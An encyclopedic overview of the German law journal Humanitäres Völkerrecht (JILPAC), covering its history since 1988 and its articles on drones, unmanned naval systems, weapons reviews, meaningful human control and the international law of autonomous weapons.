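# The journal Humanitäres Völkerrecht and its articles on autonomous weapons

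## The journal and the law it writes about

*Humanitäres Völkerrecht* is a German law journal about armed conflict. Its title means "international humanitarian law", the law that governs how the parties to a war fight, regardless of who started it. The Institute for International Law of Peace and Armed Conflict (IFHV) at Ruhr University Bochum edits the journal, which also has an English title, *Journal of International Law of Peace and Armed Conflict* (JILPAC). IFHV's *About the JILPAC* describes a wider field than the German title suggests, including human rights law, international criminal law, and the practical difficulties of humanitarian aid and peace missions. Weapons are one of the journal's many subjects, and weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI) are a small part of that subject.

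### From 1988 to the new series

The journal began in October 1988 as *Humanitäres Völkerrecht – Informationsschriften* (roughly, "information papers"), which lawyers cite as HuV-I. The general secretariat of the German Red Cross published it with the IFHV, according to Heidelberg University Library's catalogue entry for *Humanitäres Völkerrecht*. In February 1991 a five-page notice in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, *Humanitäres Völkerrecht Informationsschriften* (1991), introduced it to readers abroad as a new German-language periodical.

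The English title of *Humanitäres Völkerrecht* came later. Librarians at Heidelberg record it as a parallel title from volume 18 (2005), as does a criminology catalogue at Tübingen. That is thirteen years before the present series began, so "JILPAC" in a footnote can refer to either series. Volume numbers can also mislead, because the count restarted at 1 in 2018. Volume 5, for example, may be from 1992 or 2022.

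The fourth issue of 2015, *Humanitäres Völkerrecht Informationsschriften* (2015), gives an idea of the old series, a quarterly that cost €39.50 a year in Germany. It opened with two essays on the relation between humanitarian law and human rights, followed by three articles, a case study on the work of Doctors Without Borders, a comment on a British judgment, a conference report and a book review. Only one contribution had an English title. In the first essay, Hans-Joachim Heintze, then as now the journal's leading editor, argued that the two bodies of law increasingly overlap and that human rights fill gaps that humanitarian law leaves open in wartime. A law institute and a relief organisation ran the journal together, which fits its mix of scholarship and reports from practice.

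That partnership lasted until volume 30, and the old series ended with that volume's final double issue in 2017. The new series began in August 2018 with another publisher, Berliner Wissenschafts-Verlag. A Canadian library's record for *Humanitäres Völkerrecht* lists only the IFHV as the issuing body and omits the German Red Cross. Berliner Wissenschafts-Verlag is now an imprint of the Stuttgart publisher Franz Steiner. Franz Steiner Verlag's *Profile Berliner Wissenschafts-Verlag* dates the change of ownership to 2015, before the new series began.

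### How the journal works today

The journal, formerly a quarterly, now publishes two double issues a year, about 240 pages in all. It still accepts articles in German and English, and the Canadian librarians describe it as chiefly German. According to Franz Steiner Verlag's *Humanitaeres Voelkerrecht*, the publisher's page for the journal, authors pay no fee, translations are not accepted, and the editors try to decide within three months. The editors ask for about 6,000 words, including footnotes.

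Every article goes through double-blind review, in which author and reviewer do not learn each other's names. The reviewers come from the journal's own editorial and advisory boards, according to IFHV's *Call for Papers (2026)* for the second issue of that year. The call lists Heintze and Pierre Thielbörger as editors, and Robert Heinsch and Lisa Cohen as permanent members of the editorial board. The publisher's page, which still advertises a call for 2025, instead lists Heintze in the editorial office with Nadine Grünhagen-Rösler and Sissy Katsoni, and Thielbörger and Heinsch as cooperating.

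The journal's publisher, format and numbering changed in 2018, but the people involved largely stayed the same. Ten of the eleven advisory board members were already listed in the 2015 issue. Charlotte Lülf, Robin Geiß, Jana Hertwig, Math Noortmann and Jann K. Kleffner were on its editorial team, and Knut Ipsen, Claus Kreß, Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, Sven Peterke and Thilo Marauhn were permanent contributors. The eleventh member, Laura Hofmann, appears in neither 2015 list.

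### What a reader can get at

The IFHV's online archive offers the full text of every volume from 1988 to 2015 for free, but only the tables of contents for 2016 and 2017. Volumes from 2018 on require a subscription, and the online edition costs private customers €62 a year, according to Franz Steiner Verlag's *Humanitäres Völkerrecht*. The IFHV links to one open-access exception, a 2019 article by Heintze on the influence of humanitarian law on public international law as a whole.

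This affects how much a reader can learn about the journal's contribution on autonomous weapons. Its articles on drones and unmanned ships from 2011 to 2013 are free to read, so anyone can check their arguments. For an article from 2016 or 2017 that isn't available elsewhere, the archive gives only the author and title. For later work, a reader without a subscription can see the title and perhaps an abstract. A title alone doesn't show whether the writer wanted a ban, a new treaty or no change at all.

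Anything the journal printed between 2024 and 2026, when the United Nations expert group on these weapons did its most recent round of work, is behind the paywall. Any survey from open sources will therefore make the journal look stronger on the early questions about remote-controlled craft than on the later ones about AI, whether or not it is.

### Themes since 2018

Each double issue of the new series has a theme. The list in IFHV's *JILPAC / HuV Issues* runs to thirteen, given here in English:

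| Year | Volume and issue | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 (1–2) | Weapons and the protection of human rights |
| 2018 | 1 (3–4) | Means and methods of (armed) conflicts |
| 2019 | 2 (1–2) | 70th anniversary of the Geneva Conventions |
| 2019 | 2 (3–4) | Vulnerable groups |
| 2020 | 3 (1–2) | Business and human rights |
| 2020 | 3 (3–4) | The child in international law |
| 2021 | 4 (1–2) | Situations of crisis in international law |
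| 2021 | 4 (3–4) | 70th anniversary of the 1951 Refugee Convention |
| 2022 | 5 (1–2) | Non-state actors |
| 2022 | 5 (3–4) | Humanity in international armed conflicts |
| 2023 | 6 (1–2) | Gender identity and sexual orientation |
| 2023 | 6 (3–4) | International criminal jurisdiction |
| 2024 | 7 (1–2) | Transitional justice |

Two of the thirteen themes are about weapons, and both date from 2018, the first year of the new series. After that the editors mostly chose groups of people the law protects, courts and anniversaries. No theme mentions AI, but individual articles may, because the editors regularly invite papers outside the theme, and an essay on a targeting program could appear in an issue on almost any of these subjects.

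The list of published issues stops at the first half of 2024, but later calls for papers show what the editors were looking for. For the first issue of 2025, they requested work on international courts in IFHV's *Call for Papers (2025)*. For the second, IFHV's *Call for Papers* had the theme "The (Mis-)Use of Technology in Armed Conflicts" and listed AI among its topics, including the responsibility of states for violations in which AI systems play a part.

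The next two calls were again on other subjects. IFHV's *Call for Papers (2026)* for the first issue of that year was about climate change, following the International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion on the subject. The second issue of 2026 was to deal with enforcing humanitarian law "beyond the battlefield", through means such as sanctions, frozen assets and trials in the courts of uninvolved states.

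JILPAC's latest call, *Rights, Platforms, and Algorithms*, concerns human rights in the digital age. It is for the first issue of 2027 and is open until 15 January of that year. The suggested topics include AI regulation, free speech on social media, elections and disinformation, and the duties of business, but not weapons. Of the five calls since the start of 2025, only the one on technology in armed conflict covers both AI and war.

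### Six terms

The journal's writers assume a legal vocabulary that a newcomer needs before reading them.

An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. An example is a drone that a crew sends over a stretch of the front, where it finds and strikes a tank that nobody on the crew picked out. If a pilot chooses the tank over a video link, the drone is only an *unmanned system*, a craft with no crew on board.

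*Distinction* is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects, never civilians as such. *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which watches over humanitarian law, gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to purely civilian use. An attacker who strikes the bus after that has hit a protected object.

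*Proportionality* forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A sniper on a roof is a lawful target, but an army may not bring down an apartment block full of families to kill that one sniper.

*Precautions* are the feasible steps an attacker must take before and during an attack to spare civilians. A commander who plans to bomb an arms depot next to a school can wait until the pupils have gone home, and should call off the strike if a class turns up.

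A *weapons review*, required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, checks whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all uses. Before an army buys a drone that recognises tanks by itself, its reviewers might ask whether the drone mistakes tractors for tanks and, if so, whether that makes it unlawful everywhere or only near farms. According to a bookseller's description of *International Law and Weapons Review*, a study of Article 36, the duty also covers modified weapons, so a change to the drone's software could require another review.

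*Meaningful human control* is a proposed requirement that people keep enough say over each use of force, though how much is enough is still disputed. An officer has a good deal of control over the tank-hunting drone if they confine it to one empty valley for one hour, watch what it finds and can call it back.

### Where the definitions are still in dispute

The older rules leave room for judgement too. "Excessive" and "feasible" have no fixed measure, and *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025), a chapter on AI in targeting, describes elements of distinction, proportionality and precautions as relatively indeterminate. But these rules are settled law, while states have yet to agree on a binding text about autonomous weapons. The wording they have discussed shows where they disagree.

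The most detailed public draft is the *Rolling text* (2025) of the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS). The experts provisionally agreed to characterise such a system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. A system still counts if an operator has set the parameters of the target beforehand, so programming a drone to look only for tanks would not exclude it from the definition.

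The draft asks for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and avoids the word "meaningful". It proposes that states limit the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks. It also asks them to ensure that the system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, and that it can be switched off in time or disable itself. A commander could meet most of these demands before launch and then leave the system unmonitored, which makes the phrase acceptable to governments that want little more than existing law. Turkey's delegate gives this reading in a UN transcript, saying that the references to control and judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase.

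Others want stronger wording. The *Statement on Box V* (2026) by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, treats users' working understanding of a system as a key part of meaningful human control, since an operator who cannot foresee what a machine will do hardly controls it by pressing a button. The ICRC backed the expert group's later draft as a basis for negotiations but asked for two more rules, one banning autonomous weapons that target people and the other restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. The second rule addresses cases such as a bus, whose status depends on who is riding in it and may change between launch and strike. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object in that time.

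The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks to delegates in another UN transcript. The agreement covered 128 countries, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which the group works, met in Geneva to decide what to do next. Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, and noted that the agreement left open whether any future rules would bind states.

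## Drones and unmanned ships: the articles of 2011 to 2013

The journal's second issue of 2011 ran a 72-page collection on "Nicht-bemannte Waffensysteme und Humanitäres Völkerrecht" (unmanned weapon systems and humanitarian law). The title covers any weapon system without a crew, but the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drohnen im Kampfeinsatz* (2013), a reading list from the German parliament's library, lists the collection only under unmanned aircraft. The United States was then killing suspected terrorists in Pakistan and Yemen with drones, some of which it steered from a base in Nevada. Most of the legal argument was about those strikes, and little of it dealt with autonomy.

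### Five articles from the special issue

A year later, the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, cited five of the collection's articles in *Der Einsatz von Kampfdrohnen aus völkerrechtlicher Sicht* (2012). The paper's footnotes give page references and show where each author stood on particular points. They cite nothing from pages 81–96 or 113–131, almost half the collection.

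| Author | Pages | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Frau | 60–72 | Unmanned aircraft in wars between states |
| Philipp Stroh | 73–77 | Drones in non-international conflicts |
| Dieter Fleck | 78–80 | New and old legal questions about unmanned aircraft |
| Felix Boor | 97–104 | The drone war in Afghanistan and Pakistan |
| Wolfgang Richter | 105–112 | Whether combat drones and international law conflict |

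In the longest of the five articles, Frau treats a drone as an uncrewed military aircraft. International law doesn't forbid such aircraft in themselves, and like other state aircraft they have immunity and must carry markings. A drone strike also isn't perfidy, the offence of abusing an enemy's trust, for instance by faking surrender. The victims may not notice the drone until it is too late, but its operators haven't tricked them into trusting anyone. Frau also counts steering a drone as direct participation in hostilities, so a civilian contractor who steers one loses protection from attack while doing so.

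Fleck was stricter about killing, writing that soldiers have no right to kill an enemy they can capture without risk. A drone can't take prisoners, since its crew can only fire or break off. Fleck therefore favoured using drones only where a safe capture is impossible from the start. The ICRC had proposed a similar rule in 2009, though most lawyers did not regard it as binding, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste. A bomber or a howitzer can't take prisoners either, so Fleck's rule, if it is law, restricts much more than drones.

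Boor held drones to the same standards as other weapons but worried about a "Playstation mentality" among crews who watch the war on a screen. Richter pointed out that a jet pilot can't always tell from the air who is a lawful target either. In SWP (2013), a paper for the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, Richter argued that the problem with the American drone war was the choice of targets and the acceptance of civilian losses, which violated the principles of distinction and proportionality. An air force could commit both faults with manned jets too.

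Stroh wrote about internal conflicts, where the treaty rules are more limited, and later wrote a doctoral thesis on drones in general. In the thesis, *Humanitär-völkerrechtliche Rahmenbedingungen für den Einsatz luftgestützter unbemannter militärischer Kampfsysteme im bewaffneten Konflikt*, Stroh (2016) finds that humanitarian law adequately covers the status of the aircraft, the ground station, the data link and the staff, with some gaps in internal conflicts.

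### Remotely piloted or autonomous

A human selects the target of a remotely piloted drone, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its own, regardless of the operator's distance. A pilot in Nevada who picks out a truck in Waziristan has chosen the target, but a soldier who releases a self-targeting drone from a nearby trench has not. Automatic flight alone doesn't make a drone an autonomous weapon, since it may take off, follow a route and land by itself but still need a human order to fire.

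Military writers often describe human control in terms of a loop. A human "in the loop" must approve each attack, one "on the loop" watches and can intervene, and one "out of the loop" does neither. Stroh examines whether humanitarian law permits each arrangement, along with proposals to program ethical limits into the machine. Stroh considers the trend towards more autonomy especially problematic but rejects a general ban on unmanned combat aircraft as neither useful nor realistic. This conclusion does not extend to a ban on autonomous weapons alone, which could leave every remotely piloted drone in service.

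Three of the 2011 authors, Frau, Stroh and Fleck, appear in the same footnote on automation. As warfare becomes more automated, the state has to do more to check its targets and evaluate information in real time. Boor went further and argued, on legal as well as moral grounds, that the order to kill can't be handed over to a machine.

The Wissenschaftliche Dienste build on these articles and argue that a drone may sort images and look for patterns but may not decide to use its weapons. They give two reasons: someone must answer for the decision, and the law of war calls for value judgements that nobody can program into an algorithm. The second reason is a 2012 claim about software, and it has to be argued again for each generation of machines.

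Their own examples make this line look less secure. In what the American military called signature strikes, software compared the way people moved with patterns in a database. The software thus did much of the target selection, although a human still fired. The research service doubts that people can absorb the quantity of data involved, and suspects that human command may become a formality. It also recalls an attack in February 2010 that killed 23 Afghan civilians after analysts misread images from a surveillance drone and mistook several vehicles carrying women and children for a military target. Humans made the decisions throughout, so a lawyer can learn from the term "remotely piloted" who decided, but very little about how well they did so.

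### The weapon and its carrier

Frau's 2011 article also distinguishes the weapon from the craft that carries it. The Predator, an American drone, is a carrier, and the Hellfire missile under its wing is the weapon. Together with the cameras and other equipment needed for an attack, they form a weapon system. Rules on aircraft govern the Predator's markings and immunity, while humanitarian law governs what the crew may do with the missile.

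This suited the German government. The Foreign Office's internal paper *Völkerrechtliche Fragen beim Einsatz unbemannter Luftfahrzeuge* (2013) starts from the premise that drones are carrier systems, legally no different from other flying platforms. That seems right for a Predator, since the missile is the same whether a drone or a helicopter carries it, and in both cases a person decides where it goes.

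But Frau had already noticed that the division between aircraft and weapon was blurring. A drone does more than a rocket launcher, because it stays over the battlefield and watches before it strikes. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste conclude that a drone able to attack autonomously would need a fresh assessment as a weapon. If the software that selects the target is in the aircraft, a lawyer who examines only the missile will miss that software. A drone that dives into its target and explodes is both carrier and weapon, so the two cannot be examined separately.

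### Can a vessel with no crew be a warship?

In 2012 Frau turned from aerial drones to unmanned ships with "Regulatory approaches to unmanned naval systems in international law of peace and war". The parliamentary library's keywords for the article include warships and the law of the sea. The title and keywords don't show which approach Frau preferred, but the article is available in the free archive. The legal problem, which is well documented elsewhere, makes it hard to distinguish between a weapon and its carrier.

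Suppose a navy has an armed patrol boat with nobody aboard, steered by a naval crew on shore. Whether the boat is legally a warship matters because warships are immune from the jurisdiction of other states and are the only vessels that may carry out attacks or stop enemy merchant ships in wartime. Article 29 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) defines a warship.

The patrol boat first has to be a ship, a word the convention doesn't define. It is unclear whether unmanned craft qualify, according to *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*. National definitions can be broad. New Zealand's Maritime Transport Act of 1994, quoted in Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, includes every boat or craft "used in navigation", with or without an engine, and would cover the patrol boat.

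The ship must be one "belonging to the armed forces of a State". The navy owns the boat, so it meets this condition whether or not it has a crew. It must also bear the external marks that distinguish warships of its nationality, for which paint and a flag are enough.

The boat must also be "under the command of an officer duly commissioned by the government", whose name appears in the service list or its equivalent. This wording does not require the officer to be on board, so a commissioned officer on the list can command the boat from the container.

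The last condition, that the ship be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline", is harder to meet. In ordinary English the people who man a ship are on it, and on that reading the boat fails. The argument for a looser reading relies on the purpose of the rule. A Hague convention of 1907 set similar conditions for merchant ships converted into warships, when states wanted to prevent the return of privateers, private crews who captured ships for profit. The purpose was to ensure that those who did the fighting were answerable to a navy, as the crew in the container is.

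A non-binding 2009 expert manual on air and missile warfare defines a military aircraft as one "controlled, manned or preprogrammed" by a crew under military discipline. Supporters of the looser reading of "manned" can cite this as the sensible modern rule for ships too. The obvious reply is that the manual's drafters thought they needed to add "controlled" and "preprogrammed", while UNCLOS uses only "manned".

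A boat that finds and attacks targets by itself needs no operators in the container. An officer may still command it, in the sense of giving it a mission and an area, but nobody steers it. Its only possible crew are the people who programmed it and sent it out, and the looser reading of "manned" would have to be stretched a second time to include them. The argument for warship status is respectable for a remotely operated boat but much weaker for an autonomous one.

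Later writers have not agreed on an answer. The Red Cross article says unmanned craft are unlikely to be warships, even if they are ships. Yoshida, in *Unmanned Maritime Systems (UMS) and the Law of Naval Warfare*, calls their status highly controversial because there is basically no one on board. The US Navy takes a more relaxed view. According to Global ECCO, its 2022 legal handbook describes uncrewed systems as able to "operate independently as a ship". CIMSEC's *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships* says the question is still uncertain and that international agreements would help.

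CIMSEC mentions two other ways a navy could lawfully use a boat that fails the test, as a government ship on non-commercial service or as an accessory to a conventional warship. The first status would protect the patrol boat from seizure in peacetime but give it no right to attack. Whether a weapon is lawful is therefore a separate question from whether the boat carrying it may fire it, since the patrol boat's gun might be identical to a lawful one on a frigate.

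The distinction between ship and weapon blurs again if the boat is packed with explosives and rams its target. Nasu and Letts (2020), in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, ask whether such systems are warships, torpedoes or naval mines. A torpedo does not need a crew, so a navy that can describe its craft as a weapon has to argue about Article 29 only for the ship that launched it.

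### Where the combat zone ends

The crew on shore raises a question about location as well as status. Robert Heinsch, now on the journal's editorial board, addressed the question of location in the fourth issue of 2012, in an article on drones, the "combat zone" and the geographical reach of humanitarian law. The title doesn't indicate his conclusion, but the stakes are clear from other work of the time.

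The law that applies where a drone strikes depends on whether there is an armed conflict there. If there is, soldiers may kill enemy fighters. If there isn't, human rights law and police law apply, and a state may kill only in exceptional cases, such as to save a life. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste treat Yemen as a country without an armed conflict. They report a dispute about Waziristan, the Pakistani region bordering Afghanistan, where some lawyers argued that the Afghan war had spilled over the border. It was also unsettled whether a fighter who left Afghanistan for Yemen remained a lawful target.

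If the law of war applies wherever a fighter goes, the battlefield may include a street in a country at peace, but if it doesn't, a fighter can find safety by crossing a border. One alternative is to apply it only where hostilities take place, but Lubell and Derejko show that this leaves open what counts as hostilities and whether occasional flare-ups in an area are enough. Pejic treats who may be targeted and where as separate questions. This at least avoids mistaking an answer to one for an answer to both, since a person can be a fighter and still be somewhere the law of war doesn't apply.

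The ground station in Nevada gets less attention in public debate. A ground station contributes to military action, so it is a military objective and the enemy may attack it. Drones therefore extend the combat zone into the operator's home territory. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste infer that a state should keep such stations inside military facilities, away from densely populated areas. Operating drones from a city office block would expose everyone else in the building to attack.

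### Does existing law suffice?

Frau put this question to legal advisers of the German armed forces and the Red Cross at a conference in Ettlingen in March 2013. An article with nearly the same title appeared in the journal's third issue that year (pp. 130–136), according to Frau's list of publications, *Publikationsverzeichnis Priv.-Doz. Dr. Robert Frau* (2019). The list doesn't give Frau's conclusion. In 2011 Frau was among those who saw no need for a special legal regime, and the Wissenschaftliche Dienste agreed that such a regime would confuse the existing standards and do little about the real problems. They found humanitarian law surprisingly up to date.

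Others were less satisfied, especially with strikes away from any battlefield. The Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung, a German peace research foundation, discussed armed unmanned systems at an evening event for parliament in 2012. One finding in the published papers was that combat drones are largely unlawful outside armed conflicts and that the legal rules for dealing with threats worldwide are inadequate. Zimmermann (2013), in *Völkerrechtliche Fragen des Einsatzes bewaffneter Drohnen*, also treated human rights in the fight against terrorism as an unresolved issue after more than ten years.

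The two positions are compatible. Existing law can supply a rule for every drone strike, and states can still ignore that rule or disagree about the facts that determine whether it applies. A new treaty on drones would not obviously solve either problem.

On autonomous attack, however, the research service's paper is somewhat inconsistent. It opposes a special regime for drones and says that the law limits automation, but it leaves the exact limits to an international code of conduct, which did not exist. If those limits cannot be defined without a further document, the law is sufficient for the Predator but incomplete for its successors. Frau, who was also working on those successors, lists an expert opinion on autonomous weapons and human rights for Sweden's defence ministry, dated December 2011, and a 2014 book on drones whose subtitle refers to "automated and autonomous" warfare.

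### Which arguments need a pilot

Some of the 2011 arguments also apply to autonomous drones. An autonomous drone that nobody hears coming is no more perfidious than a remotely piloted one. Fleck's rule about capture applies too and is probably more restrictive, since a remote pilot who sees raised hands on the screen can hold fire, while an autonomous weapon would first have to recognise the gesture. The dispute over whether the combat zone includes the target's location is unchanged, but the dispute over the place the drone is operated from shrinks, because a weapon that needs no instructions after launch may need no ground station for the enemy to attack.

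Boor's worry about a "Playstation mentality" depends on a person with a joystick, whose reluctance to kill may fade with distance. An autonomous weapon's software has no such reluctance, so the worry would have to shift to the officer who launches the weapon and never sees a picture of the victim. Richter's comparison with the jet pilot doesn't transfer directly to autonomous weapons either, because it relies on the drone pilot and the jet pilot both being people looking down at other people, with similar limits. To make the same case for an autonomous weapon, its defenders would have to show how often it mistakes a civilian for a fighter, and how often a pilot does under the same conditions.

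The argument from real-time control is the hardest to apply to autonomous weapons. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, such control requires that the operator can break off an attack at every stage, because a family may walk into the target area after the drone has set out. A remote pilot is already watching and only has to hold fire. An autonomous weapon can have an abort button too, but somebody then has to keep watching over a radio link that the same paper describes as low-bandwidth and prone to failure. Armies want autonomy partly because an enemy can jam that link, and once it is down, the weapon has to detect the family without human help.

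## Weapons reviews, human control and responsibility

An army that relies on software to detect civilians in the target area has to settle three legal questions: whether it may field the weapon, who must control its use, and who is responsible for the harm if the software is wrong.

Suppose the army buys a drone that finds and attacks tanks. The army's reviewers test it on footage of tanks, tractors and buses, find few mistakes and approve it for open country. Six months later the enemy is carrying rockets in pickup trucks, so the manufacturer updates the software to recognise those trucks too. A commander launches the updated drone over farmland, where it dives into a pickup loaded with irrigation pipes and kills the farmer driving it.

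### What the journal published after 2013

No article on any of the three questions has been found from the last four volumes of the old series, 2014 to 2017. The new series then opened with two issues on weapons. The IFHV publicly lists the theme of the first, "Waffen und Menschenrechtsschutz" (weapons and the protection of human rights), but not its articles. The second, "Mittel und Methoden der Konflikt- und Kriegsführung" (means and methods of conflict and warfare), lists its contents on the cover, which the University of Potsdam put online with a conference report from the issue, Volger's *Die deutsche UN-Politik* (2018).

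One of the six articles in that second issue, Stephan Koloßa's "Hasta la Vista, LAWS", is about autonomous weapons. Its subtitle indicates that it covers the state of the debate on a ban, but not whether Koloßa wanted one. The other five are on starvation as a siege tactic in Syria, policing the high seas, university law clinics, the reach of human rights treaties abroad and inclusive schooling in Germany.

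*Technological Innovations and the Changing Character of Warfare* (Ulgen, 2019) came a year later and is the fullest treatment that is free to read. It considers what the Geneva Conventions and their protocols require of new weapons seventy years after the Conventions were adopted. It covers weapons reviews and human control in detail, and responsibility mainly as it concerns individuals. The article is on pages 215–228 of the journal's last double issue of 2019, and Birmingham City University, where Ulgen then taught, hosts the accepted manuscript.

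IFHV's 2025 call for papers, *The (Mis-)Use of Technology in Armed Conflicts*, invited further papers on state responsibility for violations involving AI, proportionality in the light of new technology, and AI and evidence. The call shows the editors' interests rather than research findings, and IFHV's public list has no entry for the resulting issue.

### May the army field the weapon?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires reviewers to check a new weapon against the Protocol and any other international law that binds their state. The duty applies when a state studies or develops a weapon, as well as when it buys one. It also covers new "means or methods" of warfare, which include equipment and tactics.

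A weapon is unlawful everywhere if it causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, cannot be aimed at a specific military target, or has effects that cannot be limited as the law requires. A treaty may also ban a particular weapon, as one does with lasers designed to blind. Soldiers using any other weapon must still comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and whether they do depends on where and how they use it.

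Ulgen also relies on the Martens Clause, which Article 1(2) of the Protocol repeats. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause leaves people under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience". Delegates adopted it at The Hague in 1899 because they could not agree whether people who took up arms in occupied territory were lawful combatants. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of dealing with the rapid evolution of military technology. Ulgen concludes that a state must assess a new weapon against the interests of humanity even if no rule mentions it. This is a good reason to review the drone, but it gives reviewers no limit on how often the drone may mistake a tractor for a tank.

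States also disagree about what they must review. Ulgen follows the expert manual on air and missile warfare, in which "means of warfare" includes the platform that carries a weapon and any device on the ground that guides the weapon to its target. But the United States excludes platforms from its definition of weapons for review purposes, and a British doctrine note of 2011 described the unmanned aircraft of the time as platforms. The division between weapon and carrier, which Frau saw blurring in 2011, could therefore determine whether anyone examines the targeting software.

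No one checks the reviewers either. A state doesn't have to publish or share its reviews, and other states' findings don't bind it, so Ulgen regards the system as self-regulation and thinks that strengthening it will probably require some form of international oversight. The United States has not joined the Protocol but accepts a customary duty to review weapons. Buchan's (2026) article on Article 36 and AI examines how far the rule is customary law and argues that a review should also help inform commanders how they can use such technology lawfully. For the drone, that would mean telling the commander which vehicles it confuses, as well as that it passed the review.

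Participants disagreed about whether reviews would stop a bad weapon at "Dehumanization of Warfare", a conference at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder) in February 2015. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a member of the journal's advisory board, convened the conference, but the journal did not publish the proceedings. The Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung published the conference report, Singer and Neugebauer's *Dehumanisierung der Kriegführung* (2015), and Springer published the papers as a book in 2018.

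Participants saw a danger in immature, partly autonomous technology. Some doubted that Article 36 would keep it off the battlefield, because many states had shown that they would ignore such limits and build whatever was technically possible. Others were confident that states would be able and willing to comply. Singer and Neugebauer call this a "Glaubensfrage", a question of faith. The description is fair as long as reviews stay secret, because outsiders can't count the weapons that reviews have stopped.

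#### When the software changes

The drone retrained to recognise pickup trucks carrying rockets should count as a "new" weapon under Article 36, even though its airframe, warhead and name are unchanged. The reviewers approved it based on tests with tanks, which do not show how often it mistakes a farmer's truck for a rocket carrier. Retraining may also have made it worse at recognising tanks. An army lawyer could argue that a software update is no more a new weapon than a new map would be, and for a small repair that may be right.

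Ulgen wants continuing reviews that take account of modifications and of the performance of "dynamic learning systems". On that view, the army should have tested the drone again before it sent out the update. A weapon that changes every week, or while it is in use, is harder to deal with because no legal department can repeat a full review that often. Reviewers would have to decide in advance how much change requires a new review, and forbid any learning that exceeds that limit.

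One proposal at the Viadrina conference was to ban systems that can teach themselves something unforeseen. The ban would not have saved the farmer, because the manufacturer deliberately retrained the drone and knew what it was supposed to learn.

### Who must control its use?

No treaty in force explicitly requires a human to control each attack, but the existing rules do assign tasks to people. Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to take precautions. When in doubt about whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one under Article 50.

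Ulgen infers from such rules that humans must exercise judgement throughout a weapon's life, from design to use. AI may assist that judgement but not replace it, and people must be able to monitor, supervise and deactivate the weapon. A human who merely flips a switch to start an attack does not exercise enough control.

Ulgen notices a difficulty with this inference. Article 48, the basic rule on distinction, addresses the "parties" to a conflict, and a state might say that it meets its duty by using good recognition software. Ulgen answers that this would be hard to defend where the situation changes quickly, where civilians and soldiers mix, or where a person's status is unclear. This answer depends on what the software can do, so it becomes weaker as recognition improves. The argument from Article 57 doesn't have this weakness, because someone still has to plan or decide upon the attack.

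Governments have added to the confusion by using several terms for the same idea. In the UN expert group in 2017, delegates used the terms human control, judgement, involvement and supervision interchangeably. Ulgen's footnotes cite the Netherlands for both "meaningful human control" and "human judgment" on the same day.

#### The case that existing law is enough

Participants in the Viadrina conference rejected meaningful human control as a legal standard. According to Singer and Neugebauer, they concluded that the same rules apply to autonomous weapons as to any other weapon, and that no special ones were needed. If a weapon can't distinguish a tank from a truck, its use is already unlawful where that distinction matters, and the fault lies with the technology. A human is also involved in every use, if only by setting the area and the task or by giving the order to launch. Ethical objections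 could influence how lawyers interpret a rule, or persuade states to ban a weapon, but had no legal force of their own.

Speakers also disagreed about whether a human presence makes an attack more humane. A machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can take greater risks to check a target before firing. But it can't refuse an order, and some participants thought the ability to refuse was essential for a minimum of humanity in war. Others replied that the law already contains most of the ethics, and that a machine only needs to be able to follow it.

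The participants' conclusion applied only to the systems of 2015, which were not fully autonomous, and the report leaves open whether later machines could make value judgements. Like the German parliament's research service in 2012, the participants doubted that anyone could program the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* argues that the use of AI is making the law of targeting itself more mechanical and objective.

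The conference also made predictability central. The law of war is made for human conduct and, according to the report, can't be used to assess a machine's unpredictable actions. The report therefore suggests that states could ban systems because nobody can guarantee that they will behave lawfully. This concedes a good deal to supporters of meaningful human control, many of whom also want the user to be able to foresee what the weapon will do. The report isn't wholly consistent, since its main findings place a human act behind every system but its abstract says that this act is missing once the human is "out of the loop".

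Thilo Marauhn, another member of the journal's advisory board, wrote a chapter in the book called "Meaningful Human Control – and the Politics of International Law" (International Law Reporter, *Dehumanization of Warfare*, 2018). The title alone doesn't show whether Marauhn agreed with the conference.

#### The case for a new rule

More recently, the ICRC (2026) has called for binding rules. It reports that armies have so far used autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often with a human supervising. It warns that looser limits on places and targets, together with swarms and AI, could erode the restrictions in humanitarian law. This is a strong argument against the Viadrina view. If autonomous weapons have caused few legal problems, this may be because armies used them cautiously, and a commander who sends one over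 farmland is not using it with the same caution.

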